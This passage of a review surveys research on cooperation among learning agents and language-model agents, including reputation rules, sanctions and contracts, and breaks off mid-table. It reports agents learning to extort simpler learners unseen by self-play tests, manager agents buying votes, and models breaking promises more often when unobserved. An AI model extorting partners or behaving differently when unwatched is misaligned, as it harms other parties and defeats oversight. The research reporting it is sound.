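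Foerster and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, known as LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ the first agent's expected reward. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if its partner would stay the same. A LOLA agent instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. This step depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the agent treats it. The agent can therefore favour a policy that makes its partner learn to cooperate. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that two LOLA agents learn to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners usually end up defecting.

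Each LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape others without adapting in return. *LOQA* (2024) lists several later methods that corrected this assumption or made the learning more stable. A LOLA agent also needs to access or estimate its partner's parameters, which competing developers are unlikely to share.

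*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement. Its agent sees a long series of games against the same partner, which learns between games. The agent trains on its total reward over the whole series, so if defecting now makes the partner less cooperative three games later, the loss counts against the defection. This also deals with the timing problem that makes ordinary learners fail when they try to reward or punish.

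### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents learn to extort ordinary learners rather than cooperating fairly from the start. The agents make cooperation worthwhile for their partners but keep most of the gains.

Suppose an extortioner cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after the partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 point and can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points in the next round. In a long game, the partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.2 points a round while the extortioner earns 1.4. The extortioner retaliates by withholding cooperation, without needing a fine. It also withholds cooperation 40 per cent of the time from a partner that always cooperates.

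When two extortioners meet, each gives the other the same incentive to cooperate, so both learn to cooperate more often and the extortion turns into full cooperation. But in the experiments this happened only if the agents had also trained against ordinary learners. Learning-aware agents that trained only against each other kept defecting, because they never saw a partner change its behaviour in response to theirs. In mixed groups, the agents moved from defection towards extortion by playing ordinary learners, and from extortion towards cooperation by playing each other.

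This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead models its partner as a learner that still behaves much like another LOLA agent, so it faces both kinds of pressure at once. When it looks many steps ahead, the modeled partner becomes an ordinary learner. Each agent then tries to extort the other, and both earn little.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested their agents in a two-player version of Cleanup, where players can briefly freeze each other with a beam, the only action that could have served as a separate punishment. The learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and to use the beam less. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with earlier methods. When learning-aware agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more evenly and used the beam even less.

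In mixed populations, these agents extorted ordinary learners while cooperating with each other, although they were not told which kind of partner they faced. A builder who tests such agents only against copies of themselves would therefore see fair cooperation and miss how they treat simpler learners.

### Working out the partner during play

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026) that agents can come to cooperate in this way without separate groups of ordinary and learning-aware agents. Their agents use sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game and can adapt to a partner during play without changing their parameters. Each agent played half its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, without being told which it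 was facing.

Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, under two different learning algorithms. Weis and colleagues then separated the process into stages:

- Agents trained only against the random programs learned to identify a partner's strategy within a game and respond with whatever paid best.
- A new agent trained against a frozen copy of such an agent learned to extort it, because the copy gave in whenever cooperating was its best response.
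- Two of these extortioners, trained against each other, learned to cooperate.

An agent's ability to adapt makes it vulnerable to extortion, and this vulnerability leads both agents to cooperate. Two further tests support this explanation. Agents that trained only against other learning agents ended up defecting. So did agents that were told at the start of each game who their partner was, because they no longer had to adapt during play and so gave their partner little to exploit.

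Ordinary training against a variety of partners replaces much of the specialized design in LOLA and its successors. Weis and colleagues see this as a route to cooperation among large sequence models, but they tested only small networks in a two-player game with two actions. The experiment doesn't show whether mutual extortion would also lead to cooperation in larger groups, where withholding cooperation hurts bystanders too.

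### Reputation and the choice of partners

Agents in large populations may rarely meet the same partner twice, so they have little opportunity to shape each other. They can still respond to a partner's reputation. Learners have often failed to use this information, including those that Dasgupta and Musolesi tested without punishment.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the outcome depends on how agents earn their reputations. A population of 500 Q-learners played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each player saw whether its own reputation and its partner's were good or bad, and a central rule updated both after every round. All four rules in the table give an agent a good reputation for cooperating with a good partner and a bad reputation for defecting against one.

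| Rule | Cooperating with a bad partner | Defecting against a bad partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Defection |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | Cooperation |

Cooperation emerged only under the two rules that let a player refuse to help a defector without losing its good reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents lost reputation whenever they defected, whoever the partner was, much as under Image Score. This may partly explain why they failed, but it can't be the whole reason, because they played the same partner for ten rounds and could have used tit-for-tat without reputations.

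Even a good rule works only if enough agents follow it. Suppose a share x of the population cooperates with good partners and refuses bad ones, while everyone else always defects. Cooperating with a good partner costs c now, and the resulting good reputation brings an expected benefit of xb in the next round. If the next round counts almost as much as this one, cooperating pays when

x ≥ c/b

With a cost of 1, half the population must already take reputation into account if the benefit is 2, but only one eighth if the benefit is 8. Chiva Gil observed tipping points of this kind, and Stern Judging required fewer agents that considered reputation than Simple Standing did. Some versions of Q-learning reached the tipping point more reliably than others, so the failures reported by Anastassacos and colleagues in 2021 and Smit and Santos in 2024 may partly reflect the learning algorithm. But in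 these simulations a central authority saw every action and never made a mistake, and the agents had only two actions.

If agents can choose their partners, a good reputation should be more valuable, because a defector may find nobody to play with. But partner choice too requires enough cooperators to choose from. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, it helped only when agents also profited from punishing defectors, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can learn to cooperate through partner choice alone.

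## Language-model agents in games with sanctions

A language-model agent, unlike a reinforcement learner, already has habits when a game begins. Some come from the human writing it was trained on, and others from its developer's further training in following instructions.

This further training affects how much agents cooperate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, compared versions of the Qwen 2.5 model with and without it in a public goods game. The versions with it contributed more in the first round, and no other factor the study varied had as large an effect on first-round contributions. However, the prompts also differed, because a model without this training can only continue a text and so got an unfinished sentence to complete.

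### The goal in the prompt

These habits can persist where they help nobody. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game without sanctions: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six copies of the same model played together, each starting with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every copy could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account. If the account ended below 120 units, a disaster might destroy everything the players had kept. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target whenever there was a risk of disaster. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing had no benefit.

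Removing loaded phrases from the prompt, such as the statement that the group "must" reach the target, did not change this. Telling each agent that only its own final payoff mattered reduced the wasted contributions for most models. When asked separately, several models could identify which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the seemingly opposite result that recent models consistently defected in single rounds of four social dilemmas. The instructions may explain much of the difference, because these agents had selfish goals, while the basic prompt used by Huynh and colleagues gave the player no goal and hinted at an equal split.

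In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for public goods and similar games. The prompts used words such as "altruistic" for half of the strategies and "selfish" for the other half. Simulated users then copied whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the population did badly. Players could not punish or reward each other, so the study does not show whether sanctions would have helped.

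### More rewards than fines

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had done with people. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. Agents in the group with sanctions could also spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or fining other members, and each token bought a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared within the group, so each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody did. The prompt explained the rules but didn't tell the agents what to aim for.

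The researchers compared four ordinary models with three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort. The first row of the table gives the human results, with the choice of group taken from the final rounds.

| | Tokens contributed | Chose sanctions | Fines per reward | Average payoff | Lost through fines |
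|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 11 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 2 |
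| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3 |

The last column follows from the rules. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the total, and a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. Any shortfall in the total must therefore come from fines, which remove 4 tokens for each one spent.

Every model gave more rewards than fines, while people did the reverse. People's preference fits the incentives, since a token spent on a fine had three times the effect of a token spent on a reward. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, where recipients of rewards gained more than the givers spent, people came to reward more and punish less. The language models preferred rewards even when each token spent gave the recipient only one token.

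Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence. But the ordinary models also had few free riders to fine, because none of their agents contributed 5 tokens or less. Agents running o1-preview contributed 5 tokens or less about half the time, and they still fined very little. However, many of these low contributors may have been in the group without sanctions, where nobody could fine them.

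The experiment also doesn't show that rewards kept contributions high, because the researchers never ran a version without the option to sanction. Llama contributed between 86 and 95 per cent of its tokens in every variation, including one in which a fine took only as much from its target as it cost the agent imposing it. Llama may contribute heavily whatever the sanctions are. When the researchers raised the multiplication factor from 1.6 to 2.5, making contributions more valuable, o1-mini contributed less. They ran each of these variations only once.

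The paper's title attributes the free riding to reasoning, but the evidence is mixed. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in how the company trained them could be responsible. Within o3-mini, higher reasoning effort went with higher contributions, but also with more fines per reward and lower earnings. At high effort, the agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished. The high-effort setting and o1-preview had only one run each, compared with five for the others.

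### Fines without a gain in cooperation

Testing whether punishment raises cooperation requires running the same game with and without punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* does this with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). It uses the four-player public goods game from earlier sections, which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran with people over ten rounds in fixed groups. In the version with punishment, a player could assign up to 10 points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The target didn't learn who had assigned the points.

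The targeting slope in the table is the additional punishment an agent received for each additional token it contributed. A positive slope means higher contributors received more punishment.

| | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – | – |
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
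| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and slightly lowered every model's. The largest model had plenty of room to improve, since it contributed only 8 of its 20 tokens without punishment, though people had more because their contributions had almost collapsed.

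Poor targeting of punishment could explain the result for some model sizes. Contributing a token already costs an agent 0.6 in the game. If the slope counts punishment points, each contributed token cost an agent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model about another 1.9 in fines, so punishment made free riding more attractive. Poor targeting cannot explain the result for the largest model, which directed more punishment at low contributors. On the same reading of the slope, each contributed token would have saved an agent of that model 0.75 in fines, more than the 0.6 it cost, yet the agents contributed no more than before.

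The draft's broader argument, that these models recognise a type of game and play it in a fixed way whatever happens in it, helps explain this. Fines can't teach agents to cooperate if the agents don't adjust to their payoffs during a game. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, as the theory of repeated games predicts. But at nearly every setting, it contributed as usual even when the prompt announced the final round.

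In the punishment results, the targeting slope changed direction between model sizes and varied substantially with the wording of the prompt, so the draft treats it as a secondary finding that needs replication. The draft also claims that punishment of contributors was strongest in the first round, before anyone could retaliate. This holds for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model started by punishing low contributors.

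The second caveat is that the program that turned the agents' replies into numbers recorded no punishment when it couldn't find a number in a reply. The amounts of punishment are therefore minimum estimates. According to the draft, the slopes are less affected, but false zeros would tend to weaken any pattern in the data, including a tendency to retaliate.

### Four names for the same sanction

A language model might react to the word "punishment" rather than to what the punishment costs. An experiment in the draft tested this by presenting the same sanction under four names. The sanction always cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The table shows contributions in the final round.

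| Model size | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 7 billion | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Harsher names did not consistently raise or lower contributions. "Punishment" produced the highest contributions at three of the four sizes and the lowest at the fourth. The draft concludes that agents contributed less because of the sanction's economic cost, not its name. However, the cost was the same in all four versions, so the test couldn't measure its effect.

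Changing the sanction's name still moved the 14-billion-parameter model's contributions by almost 5 tokens, about twice the largest effect of adding punishment. Some of this may be chance, since the draft doesn't report how much these averages varied between groups. The main finding depends less on the name. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model size and name, agents contributed less than they did without any sanction. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model with "fees".

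Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested an alternative prompt that described a community project, called the two groups "Independent" and "Accountable", and explained that members could punish those who didn't "invest sufficiently". Llama behaved almost the same as with the original prompt. Free riding by o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 per cent of its decisions, though its agents chose the group with sanctions no more often. The researchers ran the new prompt only once with each model, and it changed too many things at once to show which mattered. Anyone testing an agent that can punish should therefore try several wordings before relying on the result.

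### Three models in the donor game

In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, December 2024) let strategies develop over generations. Twelve agents played a donation game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Agents never met the same partner twice, but a donor could see what the recipient had last given and what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations.

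Without punishment, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change, and GPT-4o agents gave less and less. In a second version of the game, donors could also spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient.

| | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increase |
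| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

The Gemini agents lost resources because they punished so often. The Claude result is harder to interpret. Over five runs of ten generations, 0.06 per cent amounts to fewer than five punishments in total. The threat alone may have made donors more generous, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them.

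Chance could also explain the apparent benefit of punishment. Even without punishment, Claude's results differed widely between runs. Cooperation took hold in the three runs where the first generation gave away at least half its resources on average, and failed in the two where it gave slightly less. A small difference in the opening strategies could therefore have produced the apparent benefit.

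Withholding donations probably did more to increase cooperation. Claude's later strategies gave less to recipients who had given little, and cooperation grew less when donors could see only the recipient's last donation, not what earlier partners had done. As in the reputation models discussed earlier, donors may benefit from knowing whether someone refused to give to a free rider or to a cooperator.

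### Compared with human punishers

In most places, people mainly fine free riders, though the share of fines that falls on cooperators varies widely between cities. The Qwen models varied even more, since some sizes punished higher contributors more overall. Kuběna and colleagues found this pattern in people only among the most generous quarter of contributors. The largest Qwen model was closer to the usual human pattern. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the slope of punishment against contribution didn't change steadily as the models grew.

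The severity of fines is harder to compare. People fine a player more the less that player contributes, and the largest Qwen model did the same on average. But we can't tell from the slope of that relationship whether the model's fines were as heavy as human ones, and the recorded amounts are too low because some replies are missing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report the balance of fines and rewards, but not how fines varied with the target's contribution.

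The Qwen agents showed almost no sign of retaliation. The correlation between the punishment they received in one round and the punishment they gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size. Paál and Bereczkei also found no such link in people when players didn't know who had fined them. To test for retaliation properly, experimenters would have to let agents see who punished them and respond.

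Some agents did mention retaliation as a danger. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the reasons agents gave for their decisions. Among the models whose groups became more cooperative, about 31 per cent of the explanations for fines and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. In this game, agents' labels changed every round, so nobody could identify a particular punisher later. The models may have picked up this caution from human writing about situations where punishers can be identified. The caution might also help explain why they preferred rewards, although stated reasons are no more reliable for models than for people.

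Of these features, persistence has the least evidence. People often punish strangers they won't meet again. Gemini agents in the donor game also did this in about one encounter in seven, but they were competing to finish in the richer half, which gave them another possible reason to punish. The Qwen study announced the final round to some agents, but it recorded what they contributed, not whether they still punished.

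*Outraged AI* (2025) examines the motive for punishment more directly. It adapts Fehr and Fischbacher's third-party punishment game, in which an observer can pay to punish someone who shared unfairly. People and language models both acted as the observer over 60 trials and reported their emotional reactions. According to the paper's subtitle, the models "prioritise emotion over cost". However, a model's report of outrage is text, and it can accompany a decision to punish without having caused it.

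### Agents assigned the role of punisher

Experimenters can also tell agents whether to punish and study what happens to the group. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, using Boyd and Richerson's model, in which punishers may also penalise those who fail to punish. Eight agents running Llama 3 70B met in groups of four to eat and split the bill. Ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperating and ordering the expensive one as defecting, because the others paid most of the difference.

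The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies:

- Easy-going cooperators always cooperated and never punished.
- Punishers cooperated and punished defectors.
- Moralists did the same and also punished those who failed to punish.
- Reluctant cooperators defected until someone punished them, and cooperated from then on.

After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. It adopted the other's strategy with probability

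1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff))

An agent that was 3 units behind would therefore switch 95 per cent of the time. The eight agents included either two or three reluctant cooperators at the start. The researchers either stated the cost of punishment or left it to the language model. Each simulation lasted ten meals.

| Loss to the target for each unit the punisher paid | Two reluctant cooperators at the start | Three reluctant cooperators at the start |
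|---|---|---|
| Not stated | Reluctant cooperators took over | Reluctant cooperators took over |
| 3 | Moralists and punishers remained | Only moralists remained |
| 6 | Only moralists remained | Moralists and punishers remained |

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suggest that when no costs were stated, the language model chose fines too small to make defection unprofitable. A builder who wants fines to deter defection should therefore set the amounts rather than leave them to the agents.

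The study is preliminary by its own description, and each cell of the table comes from a single simulation. Once no defectors remain, moralists and punishers earn the same, so the formula gives an agent a 50% chance of copying another with equal earnings. In a population of eight, chance can then easily eliminate one of the two strategies. The table is therefore no evidence that a leverage of 6 works better than 3.

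The simulation also doesn't show that language models would choose to punish. The agents reliably followed their assigned strategies, so those that punished had been instructed to. A formula determined who copied whose strategy. The simulation mostly confirms that a language model can carry out rules that Boyd and Richerson had written as equations, and that large enough fines then drive out defectors.

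### Newer models, contracts and mediators

The models in these sanction experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Researchers have tested newer models in related games, including games by Huynh and colleagues and by Willis and colleagues in which players could not punish each other. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (August 2026) adds managers and elections to a public goods game and varies how visible punishment is. It looks for behaviour such as power-seeking and corruption, which an experiment with anonymous fines between equals would miss.

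Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of sustaining cooperation among six models, including some from the Gemini 3 family. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other dilemmas, and tried every combination of models. None of the four includes a separate action that lets an agent give up some of its own payoff to reduce a defector's.

Earlier sections discussed two of the four mechanisms, repetition with the same partners and reputation among changing partners. The other two, contracts and mediation, change the game before the players act.

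In a contract, players agree in advance on payments to each other that depend on their actions. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose both agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The payment works like a fine, but it compensates the victim and destroys no wealth.

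Players can delegate their decisions to a mediator, a third party whose plan is public. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who refuses to delegate in order to exploit the other then faces defection and earns at most 1, instead of the 2 each would get if both delegated. The mediator withholds cooperation on the delegating player's behalf before that player has lost anything.

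Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each support any outcome that leaves every player better off than an equilibrium of the original game. In practice, their effectiveness differed greatly, with contracts and mediation working best. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners varied. The Gemini 3 models did best overall.

In a simulated population where more successful models became more common, cooperation increased under these mechanisms. Without a mechanism, such selection normally favours defection, as it did in the larger groups studied by Willis and colleagues. A good contract makes cooperation the most profitable choice, so selection no longer works against it.

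The comparison doesn't establish that contracts are better than costly punishment, because it didn't include costly punishment. It also gave contracts and mediators advantages that agents elsewhere may lack. Someone has to observe what each player did and enforce the agreed payments, and the players have to trust the mediator to follow its published plan. Where nobody can do this, agents can only influence each other directly.

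## Agents among people and in large unsupervised groups

Nearly all the agents in the last three sections played against other programs, often copies of themselves. People who share a road or a market with an agent may treat it worse than they would treat another person. In a large unsupervised group, an agent may see others break the rules and have no way to punish them.

### How people treat artificial partners

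Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, had people play the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or an artificial agent acting on a person's behalf. People were equally likely to cooperate with either kind of partner in single games, but cooperated less with the artificial agent in repeated games. Participants who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to defect if that partner was artificial.

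The Next Web (2021) reported the same pattern in earlier experiments. People expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans, but exploited the agents more. Bahador Bahrami, one of the researchers, said that people "are fine with letting the machine down".

Why people exploit machines matters to anyone building an agent. If they do it because they don't expect retaliation, an agent that reliably withholds cooperation from defectors should change their behaviour. If they do it because they feel less guilt, the threat can still work on anyone who wants the money, but the agent will get less of the goodwill that makes many people cooperate when nobody can retaliate.

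People seem to take a machine's strategy into account. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end against learning algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold at which cooperation becomes worthwhile predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit.

People's beliefs about a machine's earnings also affect whether they cooperate with it. In *Social preferences toward humans and machines*, a 2024 online experiment with 1,198 participants, cooperation depended on how the researchers handled the machine's earnings and what they told people about them. People also formed self-serving beliefs about these earnings. Telling people that a person benefits may not be enough to secure cooperation, since Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that people exploited agents even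 when the agents were acting for someone else. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes similar games in which ChatGPT decided for one player but both players collected the money.

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, a machine could respond to exploitation only by defecting, so the experiments don't show how people would react if a machine fined them. Abbink and colleagues found that seeing people fine each other can also make others judge free riders more harshly. People who feel little obligation to a machine might treat its fines as a price and think no worse of free riding.

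### Agents that copy people

If people exploit partners they expect to cooperate, an agent that always cooperates is open to exploitation. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compared three policies for agents in a simulated population. The 1,024 simulated people played public goods games in groups of five, and higher-earning strategies spread over 10,000 generations. In each game, agents replaced some of a player's four partners.

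When the agents always cooperated, total cooperation rose in proportion to the number of agents, but the players cooperated no more. When players could set the agents' behaviour, they evolved to make the agents cooperate but defected themselves. Players became more willing to cooperate only when the agents copied the player.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let k be the number of other players in the group, ρ the share of them that are agents, and r the factor that multiplies contributions. If the agents copy a player, that player's contribution brings ρk others with it, and contributing pays when

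r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

The table gives the smallest multiplication factor at which a player in a group of five does better by contributing.

| Share of the other players that are agents | Agents always cooperate | Agents copy the player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.67 |
| 75% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 |

Slightly more than half of the other players would have to be agents at the factor of 1.6 common in laboratory experiments. The study has since appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*, according to *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society* in The Brighter Side of News. Adami says in that article that an actor who will "stand firm against a bad actor" may achieve more than one who is always good.

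The model makes copying look more effective than it would be in a real group. Each agent copies one central player, perfectly and without delay, and the model considers only that player's payoff. Suppose a group has two people and three agents, and each agent copies one of the two people at random. A person's contribution then leads 1.5 agents on average to contribute, instead of three, and the person recovers the contribution only if the factor is at least 2, rather than the 1.25 given by the formula.

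Leaving out the other players' payoffs also hides the harm that withholding cooperation does to other contributors. Hintze and Adami did not test fines, so their simulation is evidence for copying over unconditional cooperation but doesn't compare copying with punishment. The players were also programs that evolved towards higher payoffs, without the guilt and resentment that affect real people.

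Machines can also change how people treat each other. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023) describes an experiment in which people remotely drove small robotic cars toward each other on a single-lane road, where one had to swerve to let the other through. Autonomous safety systems in the cars weakened the normal reciprocity between drivers. This may be partly because a system that prevents crashes also removes the main risk of refusing to give way. Builders who want people to keep cooperating should therefore check whether an agent protects people from the consequences of not cooperating.

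### Paying to punish people who use AI

People will also pay to punish someone for relying on a language model. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), people first counted emojis in five pictures for a bonus of up to £1. Some could click a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. Another 491 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, then received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of people who had answered all five questions correctly. Each penny spent destroyed 5 pence of a bonus.

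On average, they destroyed 36 per cent of the bonus of someone who had used the model for every question, paying about 7 pence to do so. They destroyed more when the target had used the model more often. Some of the 36 per cent may not be a penalty for using the model, because some people in such games destroy others' money for no apparent reason.

The targets had used a button that the researchers offered them, and their bonuses did not reduce anyone else's. They had already finished the task, so the fines could not improve their behaviour. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that people resent rewards earned without effort, and relate this to the dislike of having less than others in Fehr and Schmidt's model. But the punishers also received a fixed £2.25, which gave them £2.65 before they spent anything, while their targets had £2. Envy can explain the fines only if the punishers compared bonuses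 and ignored the rest of the pay.

Being open about using the model didn't reliably help. People who reported not using it lost more than people the researchers had observed not using it, probably because punishers doubted the reports. But among heavy users, those who reported their use lost less than those whose use the researchers had observed.

All the targets in the experiment were people, so it doesn't show that people would pay to fine an artificial agent. It does suggest that an agent working for someone in a shared task could expose that person to punishment even if the agent did its fair share.

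### Managers who can punish

A group can avoid arguments over who should punish by giving the job to one member. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, five language-model agents play a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplication factor of 1.6. Only the manager sees what each agent contributed. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on fines and another 10 on rewards, both with a leverage of 3. Every agent is prompted to maximise its own earnings.

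Punishing can still be profitable for the manager. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20, and the manager can cancel this gain by spending 5 tokens on a fine of 15. If the agent then contributes fully, the manager receives 6.4 tokens more in every later round. The manager can't leave the fine to others, because nobody else can impose it. The budget is enough to deter two complete free riders at once. To get the same effect with rewards, the manager would have to reward all four workers in every round. This would take about 18 tokens each time, more than the manager may spend.

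The paper's abstract reports that Grok's cooperation rose from 16 to 100 per cent once a manager could punish it. But the agents could also talk to each other in the games with a manager, and talking alone had almost the same effect.

| Agents | No talk, no manager | Talk, no manager | Talk and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Grok | 4.5% or 16% | 95% | 100% |
| All Qwen | 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

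The first cell has two values because the researchers ran the same condition in two experiments. Gemini's two results were 96 and 55.5 per cent, so small differences elsewhere in the study may be due to chance. The researchers also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that contributed one token scored the same as one that contributed all 20.

Groups of five different models provide a better test, because their members could talk both with and without a manager. With an elected manager, every group cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by half a percentage point in the only group that left out Qwen, and by 9 to 19.5 points in the others. The paper concludes that a group can restrain a single defector without a manager, and four copies of Claude did keep one Qwen agent cooperating. But cooperation also fell in the mixed group that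 included Qwen and left out Grok, the other habitual defector. Whether a group with one defector can do without enforcement therefore seems to depend on its other members.

Managers could reward as well as punish in all these comparisons, so the results don't show which of the two mattered. As a manager, Claude talked, made deals and warned of punishment, while Grok said little and relied on fines. Groups did well under either manager. GPT-4o almost always contributed as an ordinary player, but as a manager it seldom used its powers and was among the weaker ones.

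Managers could also trade rewards for votes. When the manager had no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered other agents private deals, but with a salary of 5 tokens a round, every model except GPT-4o did. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke promises about their contributions when the punisher's identity was public, but did so in 2 to 4.3 per cent of cases when it was secret.

### Fines in a marketplace

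Unlike players in a public goods game, traders can refuse to deal with a cheat. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 language-model agents running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two, so it had to trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it or take the goods without paying. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to care only about their own gains.

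The researchers ran the market for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules, all of which allowed agents to talk. From round 51 they added programs that always cheated, bringing their number to 4, then 8 and finally 16. The table shows the average gains of the original traders.

| Rules added to talking | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
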